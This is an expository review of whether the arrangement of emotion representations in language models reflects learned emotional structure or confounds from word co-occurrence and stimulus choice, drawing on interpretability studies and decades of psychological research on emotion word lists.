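# Word co-occurrence and stimulus choice as confounds in studies of how language models arrange emotions

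## What emotion geometry is and how words or stimuli could distort it

Emotion geometry is the pattern of distances and directions among a language model's internal representations of different emotions. A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and it represents text internally as vectors (lists of numbers). Researchers can collect the vectors that arise while a model processes sad, frightened or cheerful text, then examine which ones lie close together and along which directions they spread out. The resulting patterns tend to be familiar from psychology. Emotions usually line up by valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) and, less reliably, by arousal (how activated or calm it is), and near-synonyms such as "afraid" and "scared" lie close together. The best-known example is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues,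 2026), which studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A language model's arrangement of emotions may reflect something it has learned about emotions, but it may also result from word co-occurrence or the researcher's choices. "Grief" often appears near "funeral" and "joy" near "wedding", so a system that only counted which words appear together might arrange emotion words in much the same way. The researcher also chooses the emotions, texts and categories, and any of these choices can affect the result. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some technical tools.

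### From text to vectors

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up each one in its embedding table, a fixed list with one vector per token. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) examines RoBERTa, a fairly small model whose table has 50,265 entries of 768 numbers each. The entry for "cold" is the same in "cold coffee" and in "a cold reply". The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds some information from the surrounding tokens to each token's vector, so in later layers the vector for "cold" depends on whether the text describes coffee or a reply. These context-dependent vectors are the model's activations.

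The table already captures a good deal of meaning before any layer runs. When Grindrod and Grindrod sorted RoBERTa's entries into 200 groups by closeness, one group had "incredible", "fantastic" and "amazing" near its centre, and another had "horrible", "disgusting" and "terrible". A third had "frustration", "sadness", "anxiety" and "turmoil", along with "excitement". These groups show emotional structure, though the third seems to be organised more by topic (words about feelings) than by pleasantness. The model learns the table's entries, like its other parameters, by predicting text, so tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to receive similar entries. Lexical co-occurrence refers to these statistics of which words appear near one another or in similar contexts.

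Researchers mostly derive emotion vectors from a model's activations by taking a difference of means. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, did this for Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with 46 layers and activations of 4,608 numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 short stories, twelve for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. Hollowell ran them through Gemma and, at each layer, averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Each emotion's vector is the average over its 1,200 stories minus the average over all 171 emotions. Hollowell then removed the main directions along which activations vary on emotionally neutral dialogue.

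As an invented example, suppose activations had only two numbers, and stories about joy averaged (7, 6), anger (3, 6), sadness (2, 2) and calm (8, 2). The overall average is (5, 4), and subtracting it leaves the vectors (2, 2) for joy, (−2, 2) for anger, (−3, −2) for sadness and (3, −2) for calm. The subtraction removes whatever all the stories share, such as being English fiction, but leaves anything that differs systematically between emotions, including vocabulary. If frightened characters hear footsteps more often than contented ones do, the fear vector will partly reflect footsteps.

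### Measuring the arrangement

The first principal component of a set of vectors, PC1, is the direction along which they vary most. Each later component (PC2, PC3 and so on) is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. In the miniature, the squared distances from the centre add up to 26 along the first number and 16 along the second, and the two numbers are uncorrelated, so PC1 is the first number and accounts for 26/42, or 62 percent, of the variance. In Gemma, the first three components of Hollowell's 171 vectors account for 26.7, 13.4 and 11.6 percent.

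Components have no labels, so researchers justify calling PC1 "valence" by comparing it with human norms, which are published averages of people's ratings of words for valence and arousal. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) describes the norms that Warriner and colleagues published in 2013, in which "happiness" and "vacation" score about 8.5 for valence on a scale from 1 to 9, while "calm", "dull" and "grain" have the lowest arousal. The comparison is a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they have no linear relation. If people rated joy 8, anger 3, sadness 2 and calm 7, the correlation with the miniature's PC1 would be .96, but a correlation based on four words would mean very little. Even Hollowell's comparison uses only 45 rated emotions. Its correlation between PC1 and valence is .72,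 with a 95 percent interval from .54 to .85, so a difference of .1 between two studies of this size could easily be due to chance.

Researchers usually use k-means clustering to find groups. The researcher chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm starts from provisional centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats until nothing changes. It returns k groups even if the data contain no real groups. Different starting centres can also produce different groups. In the miniature with k = 2, starting from joy and anger gives {joy, calm} and {anger, sadness}, a split by valence, while starting from joy and calm gives {joy, anger} and {calm, sadness}, a split by arousal. Software usually tries several starts and keeps the tightest result, which here is the valence split. The adjusted Rand index measures how far two groupings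 agree, pair by pair. A score of 1 means they are identical, and 0 means they agree no better than chance. The two splits of the miniature score −.5. When Hollowell sorted the Gemma vectors into ten groups from 50 random starts, the average index between groupings was .69.

Two models' vectors are hard to compare directly because they may differ in length and their coordinates don't correspond. Representational similarity analysis instead compares each model's table of pairwise similarities. Similarity is commonly measured by the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. The miniature's six pairs have cosines of 0 (joy and anger), −.98 (joy and sadness), .20 (joy and calm), .20 (anger and sadness), −.98 (anger and calm) and −.38 (sadness and calm). A second model with cosines of .10, −.90, .30, .10,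 −.90 and −.40 for the same pairs would match that table with a correlation of .99, regardless of the coordinates of its vectors. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) found agreement above .99 in all nine comparisons made among six Gemma 2 models. Such agreement does little to show whether the structure comes from emotional understanding or word counts, because models that learned from similar text should match in either case.

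Finally, researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a text is emotional or neutral. They usually score a probe by AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked positive case ranks above a randomly picked negative one, so .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three grief texts score .9, .8 and .4 and three neutral texts score .7, .3 and .2, the grief text scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, and the AUROC is .89. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) trained one probe for every pair of emotions and used its accuracy as the distance between the two, so emotions that are hard to tell apart count as close. But a probe can use any difference in the activations that separates the texts, so high accuracy may come from a single word.

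### Circles and families

These measurements can be compared with two main accounts from psychology. One is the circumplex, which arranges emotions around a circle with valence and arousal as its axes. In *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, Russell (1980) placed eight concepts at steps of 45 degrees: pleasure at 0, then excitement, arousal, distress, displeasure, depression, sleepiness and, at 315 degrees, relaxation. Other emotion words fall between these, and their boundaries are fuzzy, since people often sort the same word into neighbouring categories. Russell thought this overlap might explain the circular order.

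The other arrangement is basic-emotion structure, in which emotions fall into a few distinct groups such as anger, fear and joy. It comes from a theory, presented in Ekman's *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (1992), that each emotion has its own signal, physiology and antecedent events, all shaped by evolution. *What is Meant by Calling Emotions Basic* (2011) adds that a term like "anger" or "fear" names a family of related states, which share characteristics that distinguish them from other families.

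Each theory implies an arrangement of the emotion vectors, though neither is about language models. If the circumplex holds, two components should carry nearly all the variance, in equal halves if the emotions are evenly spread around the ring. Fear and anger should be neighbours because both are unpleasant and activated. The ring should have no gaps, so k-means cluster boundaries should change from run to run. Basic-emotion theory predicts tight groups with empty space between them, the same groups on every run, and fear well away from anger. It does not require a valence axis. Six equally distinct families would spread their variance over five components at 20 percent each.

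Gemma's vectors don't clearly fit either picture. The first two components explain 40 percent of the variance, too little for a flat ring, and the third is nearly as large as the second. Hollowell found that, of the ten groups, joy, anger and fear were reproducible, while the boundaries of most others shifted. A few families therefore seem to stand out from a more continuous background. Choi and Weber note that psychologists increasingly draw the valence–arousal plane as a third shape, a V with neutral at the bottom, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant states both tend to be arousing. The layouts they recovered from two models looked more like the V than like a ring.

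### Three hypotheses that are easy to run together

Suppose a study finds a clear valence axis. Someone who doubts that it reflects a grasp of emotion could mean any of three things.

The word-statistics hypothesis is that lexical co-occurrence in the training text is enough to produce the structure. The hypothesis is restricted to co-occurrence because everything a language model learns comes from regularities of text in some sense, so a broader version would be true of any finding. The hypothesis has some support. GloVe is an older method that builds word vectors only from counts of which words appear near each other. In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026), predictions from a regression on GloVe vectors correlated with human ratings of up to 13,915 words at r = .73 for valence and .58 for arousal. This shows that the vectors contain information about valence and arousal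 that a regression fitted to the ratings can extract. It doesn't show whether the vectors line up along those axes without such fitting.

The vocabulary hypothesis holds that a trained model reacts to emotional words in the text a researcher gives it. A probe that detects sadness in "I was devastated by the loss" may be detecting the loss that the sentence describes, or only the word "devastated".

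The stimulus hypothesis is that the list of emotions or the kind of text determines the axes. This could happen with principal components because they depend on which items a researcher includes. If Russell's eight concepts are spaced evenly around a circle, their variance is the same in every direction, so PC1 has no preferred direction. Adding two synonyms for excitement and two for depression aligns PC1 with the line joining those two emotions. PC1 then explains two thirds of the variance and correlates at .82 with both valence and arousal, although the original eight concepts have not moved. Psychologists have seen a similar difference in their own field. *There is no happiness in positive affect* describes two versions of the circumplex with axes 45 degrees apart and treats them as complementary accounts of one underlying structure.

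Evidence against any one of these hypotheses leaves the other two standing, and existing results supply a case for each.

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) bears on the vocabulary hypothesis because it used short scenes without emotion words. In one, a kitchen table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and across from it stand a photograph and a small urn. Probes on six models distinguished the emotional scenes from matched neutral ones with an AUROC of 1.000, so the models were not just detecting words like "devastated". But word statistics could still explain the result. The models were trained on text full of emotion words, where urns and untouched plates presumably appeared near "grief", "widow" and "mourning", and removing those words from the test scenes does not remove the associations already stored in the weights. The stimulus hypothesis also remains possible, since Keeman chose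 the eight emotions and the topics used to convey them.

The arousal axis in Gemma is evidence against at least the simplest word-statistics explanation. When Hollowell built emotion vectors from the embedding table alone, their second component correlated with human arousal ratings at only .18. Two thirds of the way up the network, the correlation was .67. Averaging table entries is evidently not enough to produce that axis. However, the deeper layers might still be responding to combinations of agitated words in the stories, and the result does not count against that version of the vocabulary hypothesis. The choice of emotions also matters, because the axis became unreliable when Hollowell shortened the list. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), which uses 27 emotion labels, likewise reports that arousal is spread over several secondary components.

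Hollowell found that the valence axis was stable across lists of different sizes, which counts against the idea that the choice of list creates it. But the same axis already correlates with human ratings at .48 in the embedding table, which contains only stored word vectors. An axis can therefore be stable across lists because the word statistics behind it are the same for every list. Its stability also doesn't show which words in the stories the model is responding to.

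Keyword-free text, which conveys an emotion through events and behaviour without using emotion words, is the standard remedy in this field, but people easily overestimate it, and it has limits even against the vocabulary hypothesis. Hollowell's comparison of Gemma models includes a baseline that uses only word counts and no model. It takes each emotion's word counts in stories on half of the topics and finds the closest match among 171 emotions in stories on the other half. It picks the right emotion about 88 percent of the time, and deleting the single-word emotion names does not change the score, because the remaining vocabulary still identifies the emotion. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a collection of keyword-free scenes, gives a similar warning about its texts on loathing. Phrases such as a "scheduling problem", applied to a child, may have occurred near disgust in the training text even though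 no word for disgust appears in the scene.

Testing the word-statistics hypothesis requires controlling what a system learns from during training. A researcher can check how much of the structure appears in systems that learn only from co-occurrence, or can alter the co-occurrences and learn new vectors from what is left. Both are possible with word-embedding methods such as GloVe. The direct experiment would be to retrain a large language model on text without emotion words, but this would be very expensive.

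### Why a statistical origin need not make the structure unreal

Even if the word-statistics hypothesis is correct, the geometry is not necessarily an artefact, as the months of the year show. Language models arrange the names of the months in a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this circle to co-occurrence, since how often two months appear together depends on how far apart they are in the year. These word counts reflect the seasons. "Ski" often appears with December and "beach" with August because of what people do in those months. So the circle is a correct picture of the calendar even though it comes from word statistics.

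Emotional life could shape which words occur together, as the season does. People write about funerals in sad words because funerals are sad, so a model that learned only from the words would still pick up some of the structure of emotional life. This remains only an analogy unless the same structure also appears where words have less influence. *The Structure of Current Affect* (Barrett and Russell, 1999) reports that two dimensions, pleasure and activation, appear in the meanings of emotion words across many cultures, and also in people's reports of their own feelings and in ratings of facial expressions. Self-reports also depend on words, so the facial expressions are better evidence. Russell cites a 1962 experiment in which Abelson and Sermat asked people only how similar pairs of faces were, without giving them any emotion categories. The judgements still fell into two dimensions, one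 of them pleasantness.

Russell proposed the circle both as the structure of the feelings people report and as the mental map laypeople use when they think about feelings. Writing presumably conveys the map more directly than the feelings, and such a map can be wrong in places or reflect only one culture's conventions.

Word use also depends on things other than emotional life. In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, the pleasant end of the valence direction in GloVe has words like "exquisite" and "celebrate". The unpleasant end has "accusations", "criminal", "violent" and "heinous", which sound more like court reporting than a description of feeling miserable. Even so, this direction matches human valence ratings at .73.

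## Word lists in human emotion research and the axes they produce

Psychologists faced versions of the word-statistics and stimulus hypotheses decades before anyone could examine the inside of a language model. They had to choose which emotions to ask about, and mostly had to ask in words. If the emotions in their data formed a circle or a set of families, that structure could have come from the choice of words or from the words' meanings, rather than from the emotions themselves.

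### Twenty-eight adjectives

Russell based his 1980 circle on 28 adjectives that he chose to represent the whole domain of affect. They include "angry", "sad" and "happy", but also "sleepy", "tired", "droopy" and "at ease".

In one task, 36 students at the University of British Columbia put each word into one of eight categories, such as excitement or misery. They then arranged the eight category names around a circle, with opposite feelings facing each other, and ten of the 36 produced exactly the order Russell had predicted. Russell calculated each word's angle from how often students had put it in each category. This method places every word at some angle, because Russell had already spaced the categories 45 degrees apart. The data could still have contradicted the order of the categories or shown that students disagreed about where the words belong, but neither happened.

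In a second task, which did not presuppose a circle, 34 other students who had never taken a psychology course sorted the words by similarity into 4 groups, then 7, 10 and 13. Russell counted words as similar if they often shared a group, and analysed the results with multidimensional scaling, which draws a map with similar items close together. Stress, a measure of misfit, fell from .288 with one dimension to .073 with two, but only to .053 with three. The words again lay roughly in a circle on the two-dimensional map. Direct ratings of each word's pleasantness and arousal, from at least 27 people per word, gave almost the same arrangement.

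All of these methods used the same 28 words, so their agreement is not evidence of what another list would have produced. The words were also very evenly spread. Pleasantness and arousal correlated at only .03 across the list, and the circular arrangement has exactly 14 words on the pleasant side and 14 on the unpleasant side. A circle is easier to find in such a list than in one that includes, for example, twenty words for misery.

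Russell also analysed 343 students' ratings of how they felt that day, which used the same words apart from two replacements. Two components explained 45.8 percent of the variance. When Russell kept five components, anger, alarm and sleepiness each had its own, which looks a little more like a set of emotion families. Scales of pleasure and arousal were nearly unrelated across the word list but correlated at .36 in these students' reports.

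Russell attributed that correlation to the fact that self-reports mix how far words overlap in meaning with how often the states they name occur. The students were on average more bored than angry, and more delighted than tranquil. If unpleasant states are mostly sluggish and pleasant states mostly lively, pleasure and arousal will rise and fall together, even though they are separate concepts. Word counts in text could have the same problem, since people presumably write about some emotional states much more often than others.

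### From a circle to families

A longer list and a different analysis produced families of emotions. In 1987 Shaver, Schwartz, Kirson and O'Connor collected similarity judgements of 135 words that people regard as good examples of emotions. According to Hupka, Lenton and Hutchison (1999), in *Universal Development of Emotion Categories in Natural Language*, the words fell into 25 categories of synonyms, which belonged to the larger families of love, joy, anger, sadness, fear and perhaps surprise.

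The task was much like the card sorting done by Russell's 34 students, but the analysis differed. Hierarchical clustering starts with each word in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. Like k-means, it returns groups even if the data contain none. It would merge Russell's eight evenly spaced concepts into pairs and then into larger groups, and an arbitrary tie-break would decide whether excitement joined pleasure or arousal. A tree and a circle can therefore describe the same judgements. In *The global meaning structure of the emotion domain*, Fontaine and Scherer found four dimensions with one analysis of a set of emotion word ratings and a few main categories with another analysis of the same ratings.

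The choice of words also affects the arrangement. Russell told the sorters that the words described moods, feelings and temporary states as well as emotions, a description broad enough to include "sleepy" and "tired", which mark the bottom of the circle. A list of good examples of emotions would tend to omit them, leaving a gap between "bored" and "calm". The longer list has 135 words in 25 categories of synonyms, so a typical word has about four near-synonyms on it. That guarantees some tight groups at the lowest level of the tree, which makes the larger families the more informative result.

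Any such list also depends on the language it comes from. Hupka and colleagues applied the 25 categories to a sample of the world's languages and found that most had added emotion categories in a similar order, with anger and guilt first. If a language named only those two, a researcher working in it would have no words for pleasant emotions to compare them with, and so could not find a valence axis even if its speakers felt pleasant emotions too.

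### Four dimensions, or twenty-seven

Asking more detailed questions about emotion words adds dimensions. *The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional* (Fontaine and colleagues, 2007) used 144 features instead of overall similarity. The features cover how a person judges the event, bodily changes, facial and vocal expression, what the person feels inclined to do, the feeling itself and attempts to regulate it. According to the University of Geneva's *The Grid Project*, the questionnaire has 24 emotion terms, and raters judge how far they could infer each feature when someone in their own culture uses the term. The ratings give a list of 144 numbers for each term.

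Fontaine and colleagues studied three languages and needed four dimensions to represent the differences between terms. Pleasantness was the most important, followed by power or control, arousal and unpredictability. *Surprise in the GRID* (2017) describes a later version with 142 features and also reports four dimensions, from data in 23 languages and 27 countries. The power dimension presumably separates anger from fear, which are close together on Russell's circle. Unpredictability, which *Surprise in the GRID* calls novelty, reflects how sudden and unexpected the event was. Because there are only 24 terms, this dimension might depend a good deal on whether "surprise" is one of them.

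Russell argued in 1980 that extra dimensions such as dominance describe the causes or consequences of an emotion, not the emotion itself. Many of the 144 features concern those causes and consequences, including how the person judges the event and what the person is inclined to do next. So the dispute over whether there are two dimensions or four is partly about what belongs to the meaning of an emotion word. Researchers also chose the features, and more questions about heartbeat and sweating would probably have increased the variance along arousal, which came third here, without any change in what raters believe about emotions.

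Cowen and Keltner (2017), in *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients*, showed people 2,185 short videos instead of words and asked what they felt, though the answers still relied on words. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, which reanalyses the data, gives the number of participants as 853. For each video, between 9 and 17 people answered yes or no to 34 emotion categories, such as amusement and awe. Nine others rated it on 14 scales, including valence and arousal. Cowen and Keltner needed at least 27 dimensions to account for the category judgements, and found gradual transitions between categories that other theories treat as separate.

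Cowen and Keltner's 27 dimensions are not directly comparable with Russell's two. Russell stopped where another dimension no longer improved the fit much, while Cowen and Keltner counted every pattern that people reported reliably, including small ones. Barrett and colleagues objected that Cowen and Keltner's method was confirmatory, so the researchers' expectations might have shaped the result. They recommended a conventional rule that keeps a dimension only if it accounts for more variance than a single category would. Cowen and Keltner (2018), in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, replied that their method estimates the number of dimensions from the data. They argued that the conventional rule excludes a category such as awe if people report it reliably but in a different pattern from every other category. This seems right, but a few large dimensions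 can still account for most of the variance even if two dozen small ones are real.

The choice of categories and videos also affects the result. Ratings on 34 categories can't have more than 34 dimensions, so a study with ten categories could not have found 27. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* explains that the researchers originally found the videos by searching the web for phrases and situations related to the same 34 categories. Someone who searches for awe will mostly find videos that other people find awe-inspiring, so the collection already has some of the structure of the category list.

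Cowen and Keltner's comparison of the two kinds of ratings is perhaps more important than the number. The 34 categories captured most of the information in the 14 scales, but the scales left much of the variation in the categories unexplained. Some of this asymmetry was unavoidable because linear predictions from 14 scales can vary along at most 14 dimensions. The asymmetry is still a reason to doubt that valence and arousal alone can capture what people report feeling.

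### How the balance of a list decides the first axis

An imbalance between pleasant and unpleasant words can change the direction of PC1, just as extra synonyms did for Russell's eight concepts. Suppose every word has a valence of +1 or −1 and, independently, an arousal of +0.7 or −0.7. If half the words are pleasant, valence has a variance of 1, while arousal has a variance of 0.7², or 0.49. PC1 is therefore valence, and it accounts for 1/1.49, or 67 percent, of the total variance.

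If 90 percent of the words are unpleasant, with high and low arousal still equally common among both kinds, the average valence becomes 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, and the variance of valence falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The variance of arousal is still 0.49, so PC1 is now arousal, with 0.49/0.85, or 58 percent, of the total variance. PC1 has changed only because the mix of words changed, since each word keeps the same valence and arousal. The switch happens when about 86 percent of the words are unpleasant, so the list has to be lopsided. A larger spread in arousal would lower that threshold, to about 72 percent if arousal were +0.9 or −0.9.

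Leaving out one kind of word can also tilt the axes. Suppose a list has equal numbers of pleasant activated, pleasant calm and unpleasant activated words, but no unpleasant, low-arousal ones such as "gloomy" or "bored". Valence and arousal then correlate at −.5 across the list, and PC1 turns 27 degrees away from valence. If PC1 is oriented so that pleasant words score higher, it correlates at .97 with valence and −.70 with arousal. A researcher who checked only the correlation with valence would call it a nearly perfect valence axis.

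Researchers can weight the words so that pleasant and unpleasant ones count equally. But they then have to choose in advance to balance valence, which is awkward if they are testing whether valence is the main axis. The same arithmetic applies to a language model's emotion vectors, where the choice of list does affect the arousal axis.

### Do the ratings describe feelings or words?

Even with a perfectly balanced list, ratings might reflect only what the words mean. Personality psychologists had a similar dispute about traits. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, describe Shweder and D'Andrade's "systematic distortion" hypothesis, which holds that ratings of people's behaviour from memory correlate mainly because the words are related in meaning, and less because the behaviours occurred together. For instance, someone who remembers a colleague as talkative may also tick "outgoing"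 without recalling any other outgoing behaviour. Shweder and D'Andrade concluded that personality traits are largely a fiction.

Romer and Revelle replied that meaning is logically involved in observing behaviour as well as in recalling it. The same lively conversation can count as both talkative and outgoing, so correlated ratings need not come from errors of memory. Semin and Greenslade, in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, argued that similarity of meaning distorts ratings on trait adjectives but not on verbs for particular behaviours. If they are right, mood research is vulnerable to this distortion, because it relies heavily on adjectives, as Russell did.

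Russell faced the same objection about emotions. Judgements about words and reports of feelings had produced much the same circle, so the students' reports might merely have reflected how they understood the words. Russell answered that experience itself depends on this understanding. People use concepts such as "happy" and "sad" to interpret cues from their bodies and surroundings, and they experience that interpretation as a feeling. This position is coherent, but it and the distortion hypothesis both predict that word judgements and reports will agree, so finding this agreement does not favour one over the other.

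Schimmack and Reisenzein suggested in 1997 that people judge two emotion words to be similar because they have often felt the two emotions together. *Mental representations of affect knowledge* (Barrett and Fossum, 2001) tested this with 16 people, who rated the similarity of all 120 pairs of 16 words, then reported their feelings three times a day for 90 days. For each person, Barrett and Fossum correlated the similarity ratings with how strongly the feelings had varied together. The two were clearly related, with correlations averaging .55 and ranging from .31 to .72.

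The participants differed much more in how they experienced emotions than in how they rated the words. Some tended to feel several unpleasant emotions at once, while others felt them separately, yet nearly everyone's similarity ratings produced the same circle. If anything, people who often felt nervous and sad at the same time rated those two words as less similar. None of twelve comparisons of this kind was statistically significant, though with 16 people only a large effect would have reached significance. Barrett and Fossum concluded that similarity judgements draw on both the meanings of words and memories of experience.

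In *Feelings or Words?*, Barrett (2004) compared word judgements with reported feelings in three studies of 53, 118 and 85 students. The students judged how similar emotion words were and reported their feelings repeatedly over 28 or 60 days. When judging the words, they gave more weight to arousal than to valence. In the study of 118 students, the average weights were .68 for arousal and .54 for valence, on a scale from 0 to 1.

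For each student, Barrett made a table of how strongly the reported feelings varied together and compared it with tables of how far apart the words lie in valence and in arousal, much as in representational similarity analysis. Valence had the higher average score, .63 against .31 for arousal. This reversed the order found in the other task, and the same reversal appeared in all three studies. The leading axis therefore depended on the task, even when the same people used the same words. If reports of feelings only repeated the meanings of words, arousal should have come first in both tasks.

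Word meanings did have some influence on the reports. Students who gave arousal more weight when judging words also emphasised it more in their reports, with correlations between .21 and .47. For valence, the correlation was significant only in the study of 85 students. Barrett also cites evidence that does not depend on word ratings. People whose reports emphasised arousal were better at detecting their own heartbeats, while the weight they gave it when judging words was unrelated to this ability. Barrett (1996) had earlier considered whether people simply choose socially desirable words when rating their moods. Desirability did affect the ratings, but so did how pleasant and aroused people felt.

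These results make a purely verbal explanation of self-reports hard to defend. However, Barrett acknowledges that nobody can measure the experience of an emotion separately from how people put it into words, so the results do not prove that the reports are accurate.

Fontaine, Veirman and Groenvynck, in *From meaning to experience*, tried to bring the feature ratings closer to experience. Adults chose three words for the most intense emotional episode of their day, then rated the episode on 137 features. Average ratings for the 95 most common words gave nearly the same four dimensions as the ratings of word meanings. But someone who has called an episode "anger" may then report the features that anger is supposed to have, much as Shweder and D'Andrade would expect. Averaging by word also hides differences between episodes with the same name. Emotion vectors from language models have a similar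 weakness if the stories used to derive them were also written from the name of an emotion.

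## How shared contexts alone can arrange emotion words in a circle

A system built only from word counts has no feelings to draw on, unlike the people who rate emotion words. If such a system places emotion words in a circle, a similar circle in a language model is weak evidence of anything beyond word counts. Karkada and colleagues traced the circle of months to word counts and worked out when such a circle appears.

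### From word counts to waves

The proof covers word-embedding methods that learn only from co-occurrence, such as GloVe and word2vec. It starts from a score for each pair of words. Let P(a, b) be the share of all nearby word pairs that consist of words a and b, and let P(a)P(b) be the share expected by chance. The score is P(a, b) minus P(a)P(b), divided by the average of the two. A pair that appears together as often as expected by chance scores 0, one that appears twice as often scores .67, and one that appears half as often scores −.67.

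Training gives each word a vector. The dot product of two vectors (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) comes to approximate the pair's score, and with enough dimensions the match is exact. The table of scores therefore determines the geometry. The principal components are the table's eigenvectors, so calculating them requires no training. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, and multiplying it by the table scales every entry by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. The list gives each word's position along one component, and components with larger eigenvalues account for more of the variance.

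Karkada and colleagues then assume that a pair's score depends only on how far apart the two words lie on some underlying line or circle. January and March should score the same as June and August, since both pairs are two months apart. This is called translation symmetry, because shifting both words by the same amount doesn't change their score.

Suppose the words stand at equal intervals around a circle, and C(d) is the score of two words separated by an angle d. If the table of scores is multiplied by a list containing cos θ for each word, where θ is the word's angle, the entry for the word at θ is the sum of C(d) cos(θ + d) over every separation d. Since cos(θ + d) equals cos θ cos d − sin θ sin d, this sum is cos θ times the total of C(d) cos d, minus sin θ times the total of C(d) sin d. The second total is zero, because C(d) is the same clockwise and anticlockwise while sin d changes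 sign. The result is cos θ times a constant, so the cosine wave is an eigenvector. The same steps with sin θ give the same constant. The two waves are therefore a pair of components with equal variance, and plotting one against the other places the words on a circle.

The argument also applies to waves that go round twice or more, so symmetry alone doesn't make the circle the first pair of components. That depends on how the score falls with distance. For months and years it falls roughly exponentially. On a circle of circumference 2, the wave that goes round n times then has an eigenvalue proportional to 1/(1 + π²σ²n²), where σ is the distance over which the association fades. The slowest wave, which forms the circle, has the largest eigenvalue and so comes first. However, the second pair of components always has more than a quarter of the variance of the first, and with many words the circle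 can never account for more than 61 percent of the total.

The simplest version of the proof also assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues. The Wikipedia table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so Karkada and colleagues prove the result again under a weaker assumption that allows them.

### Tests on months, dates, years and states

Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences among the 25,000 most common words in 3.37 million Wikipedia articles, using a window of 16 words on either side and giving closer pairs more weight. The score for each pair of months depended mainly on the interval between them, and the resulting vectors formed a circle in calendar order. The researchers had to leave out "May" when calculating the components because it is also a verb. When they treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates also traced the predicted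 curves in the higher components.

The years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve with kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars that the years around them don't fit the pattern of the others. For the 48 contiguous US states, a model in which the scores depend only on the distance between the states' centres predicted the components broadly correctly, though this was a looser test because the exact formulas require equal spacing. Activations from the small model Gemma 2 2B showed similar patterns for months, years and states. The proof doesn't cover such models, but the agreement suggests that word counts shape their geometry too.

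The circle of months also remained after the removal of what looks like its main source, the co-occurrence of months with each other. Karkada and colleagues describe the change as removing every sentence in which two months appear together, but in the experiment they edited the table, setting every score between two months to 0, the value for chance. Vectors of 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in the right order around a circle. The information came from other seasonal words, such as "ski". A table of only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

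This robustness comes from the size of the table, where the months' scores with each other fill only 144 of 625 million entries. The time of year affects the scores of many words, and the more words it affects, the larger the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves. When it affects enough words, a change to 144 entries is too small to disturb the waves.

If emotion works the same way, deleting every sentence that contains two emotion words would change the geometry little, because context words such as "funeral", "wedding" and "trembling" would supply the missing associations. Testing the word-statistics hypothesis by editing the training text would therefore require editing a great deal of it.

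### Eight emotion words

Russell's eight concepts illustrate how the theorem would apply to emotion. Neighboring concepts are 45 degrees apart on the circle. Suppose the similarity between any two concepts is the cosine of the angle between them. Pleasure then has a similarity of 1 with itself, .71 with excitement, 0 with arousal, −.71 with distress, −1 with displeasure, −.71 with depression, 0 with sleepiness and .71 with relaxation. If the similarities for all eight concepts are put in a table in this order, each row has the same values as the row above, shifted one place.

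The cosine wave has these same eight values. Multiplying it by the first row gives 1 + .5 + 0 + .5 + 1 + .5 + 0 + .5 = 4, and since the wave's first entry is 1, its eigenvalue is 4. The sine wave also has an eigenvalue of 4. The eigenvalues must add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is 8, and none is negative, so the other six are zero. PC1 and PC2 therefore each account for half the variance, and plotting one against the other gives a perfect circle.

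In practice PC1 usually follows valence, so valence must count for more than arousal. The cosine similarity is the sum of a valence part, the product of the cosines of the two words' angles, and an arousal part, the product of their sines. Weighting the valence part 1.93 times as heavily raises its eigenvalue to 7.72 and leaves the arousal eigenvalue at 4. PC1 then accounts for 66 percent of the variance and PC2 for 34 percent, and the circle becomes an ellipse 1.39 times as long as it is wide. Hollowell's first component for Gemma 2 27B is also about twice as large as the second.

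But an ellipse breaks the symmetry. Pleasure and excitement now have a similarity of 1.36, while excitement and arousal have a similarity of .71, although both pairs are 45 degrees apart. Unequal first components are therefore evidence against exact circular symmetry, at least if the list covers the circle evenly. Gemma's components don't come in pairs of similar size either, since the second is closest in size to the third.

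No published study seems to have tested whether the co-occurrences of emotion words have this symmetry. Karkada and colleagues tested only words for times and places, so applying their theorem to emotion is an inference. Researchers could fairly easily test this by taking emotion words whose angles are known from human ratings, counting how often they appear together, and checking whether pairs separated by the same angle have the same co-occurrence score.

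Emotion words may not fit the model that explains the months. In that model, every passage of text has a time of year, each word is more likely at some times than at others, and all times of year are equally common. For emotion, a mood would replace the time of year. But moods are not equally common among Russell's students or, presumably, in writing. Two words from a crowded part of the circle could then score differently from two words equally far apart elsewhere.

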